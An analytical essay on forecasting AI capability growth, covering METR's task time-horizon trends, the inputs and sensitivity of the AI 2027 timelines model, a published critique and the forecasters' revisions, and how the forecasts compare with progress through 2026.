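In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the trend since 2023 from that model gives a one-month horizon in March 2028 with the old tasks and September 2027 with the new ones, so the change of tasks alone made the date six months earlier.

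A correction in March 2026 changed the forecast less. METR had made a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, reports that fixing the mistake cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that delays the forecast by about five weeks.

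Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability would produce a large rise in the measured horizon. This could explain some of the faster growth since 2023, but not all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly well past 30 minutes.

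METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential trend by comparing fits up to March 2025, in which an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola is only one kind of curve that grows faster than an exponential, so the comparison doesn't rule out others, such as the one the *AI 2027* team's forecast relied on heavily.

### The inputs to the AI 2027 model

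*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A leading company could run 30 times as many agents of this AI as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The simpler of the paper's two models extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured at an 80% success rate. Brackets show 80% ranges, and a year of work means 2,000 hours.

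| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, no range | Same |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of faster growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of slower growth | 10% | 10% |
| Change in each doubling time if growth is faster or slower | 10%, no range | Same |
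| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

Lifland's forecast required a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet both had a median date in 2027. The assumption of faster-than-exponential growth explains much of why the dates were so close.

### Why the starting value hardly matters

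In the faster-growth case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 1 unit of time, the next takes 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The time for n doublings is

total time = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

Each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The table leaves out the model's other steps.

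| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if each takes 4.5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Under exponential growth, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need another 13 years. In the faster-growth case it needs another eight months.

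Lifland's plausible range for the horizon needed runs from one month to 1,200 years, yet the whole range moves the date by only 13 months in the faster-growth case. The model had no range for the 10%, even though varying it has a larger effect. The wait for Lifland's horizon would be 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%, a difference of 23 months.

### The critique and the reply

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, made this the main objection. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, reports that another reader ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median, however, was 2035, about eight years later than in the published forecast, because only some of the runs used the faster curve. The curve therefore determined where the forecast peaked, but the starting value still affected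 the median.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One was the AI 2027 curve with its parameters re-estimated, which reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months by then. METR's original trend had only about a dozen leading models behind it, too few to choose between curves like these. A good fit to the past therefore wasn't enough to justify giving one of them a 40% or 45% chance.

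Another objection was that a sensitivity test used too narrow a range. Lifland and Jurkovic's more complex model starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. To estimate that date, they fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, and they reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. They had a reason to assume a high ceiling, because estimates of the best possible scores averaged 1.67, but the test didn't measure how much the date depended on that assumption. titotal then found that the simulation didn't use the fitted date, because the forecasters had entered their own ranges by hand.

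Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found real mistakes, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally the model would include uncertainty about it. They still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also defended using judgment where data are missing, since a forecast based only on measured trends would leave out factors they considered highly relevant.

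In notes he later added to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland gives a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test, which is that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance of the faster curve. The two inputs depend on each other, so changing only one produces a combination the forecasters never intended. That doesn't explain why the horizon needed had so little effect when the forecasters varied it themselves. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the challenge but finds that titotal in places demands too close a match with past data.

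### How the dates moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, following suggestions from another reader. The median of the simpler version moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and he published the approximate effect of each change:

| Change to the model | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Faster growth becomes more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
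| A range for software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| A range for the 10% change per doubling | 1 month later |
| A higher starting share for software | 1 month earlier |

Replacing the single value of 10% with a range barely moved the median, because faster and slower values partly offset each other. A range mainly affects how widely the dates spread, so the small change in the median doesn't show that using 10% was harmless. Most of the shift in the median came from a change to the model's structure.

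An error in the code also went unnoticed for months, and varying the inputs would not have revealed it. Both models assume that AI speeds up AI research more and more as it improves. titotal ran that part of the model backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. In December 2025 the team reported the error, a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up. In the team's example, research halfway to the superhuman coder should have run at 1.87 times normal speed, but the code gave 3.06. The bug shifted the median of the more complex model by about nine months.

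The team replaced both models that month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions with Lifland's inputs at their medians. The old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model forecast one in December 2031. About two of the five years between the first and last dates came from a smaller boost from AI to AI research. Changes to input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each. These modelling changes affected the team's views more than new evidence about AI did.

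Kokotajlo also changed the shape of the trend while keeping his other inputs fixed. Assuming exponential growth delayed his date for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, by five years, to 2034. With the faster recent trend, in which horizons doubled about every four months, the date was 2030 even with exponential growth. He doubted that he should keep the other inputs fixed, because changing the trend may also require changing the horizon that counts as enough for an automated coder.

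AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the team switched to METR's new task set.

By summer 2026 the team no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Estimates of current uplift ranged from 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months,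 and starting from 4 gives 13 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

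### What each forecast quantified

| Forecast | Given a range or alternative values | Fixed | Mentioned or assumed, without a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Samples of tasks, runs and AI models; human times; fitting settings; recent trend | Exponential growth; one-month target | Difference from real work; future changes in the trend |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | Horizon needed; doubling time; shape of growth; speed and cost; companies' lead | Starting horizon; 10% change per doubling | No catastrophe, government slowdown or supply disruption |
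| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Shape of growth; effect of AI on research; many other inputs | Data improve in step with algorithms | Shortage of training data; unknown faults in the model |

Adjustments made outside the model sometimes mattered more than the ranges. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown faults. He published both dates, which shows that his judgment added about a year and a half. The April 2025 forecast also gave separate "all-things-considered" dates that allowed for geopolitics and the economy, but it did not break down the adjustment.

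### Forecasts against outcomes

Neither forecast's target date has arrived, but the growth rates can already be compared with what happened. METR's 207-day doubling time, starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, gives a horizon of 6 hours by early April 2026. The fast end of the interval gives 8 hours, and the trend for 2024 models gives 10. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, and Metavert reports that an early version reached at least 16 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 114 days or less.

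The miss is large even allowing for slight changes in METR's task set and the roughness of its measurements for tasks of that length. METR's 95% interval described uncertainty about the past trend and was not meant to cover a change in that trend. A reader who used it as a range for future growth would have been wrong within a year.

A forecaster who now works at METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions for 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month after she made them. Extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend had given a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

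Scores have also risen on a broader measure, the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists scores of 152 and 153 for two leading models released in November 2025, and a best score so far of 173.

In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that pace, the score would reach 173 in almost ten months.

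AI progress has so far been faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than the *AI 2027* scenario. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are combined. The figure is approximate because the *AI 2027* team graded its own work and had dropped some older predictions from the comparison. The team also acknowledged getting some events wrong. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of that.

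The shape of the trend is still in dispute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster pace since 2024 to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when that training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues instead that growth on easy-to-check software tasks is already well into the faster-than-exponential stage. The scores on Epoch's index show no slowdown yet, but they fit a faster exponential about as well as a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date.

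Longer horizons would help to separate the two, because the curves move further apart with every doubling. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR concludes in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that it has to build much longer ones. These take more time and money to create, and METR has to pay people to work through them before it can use them to test an AI.
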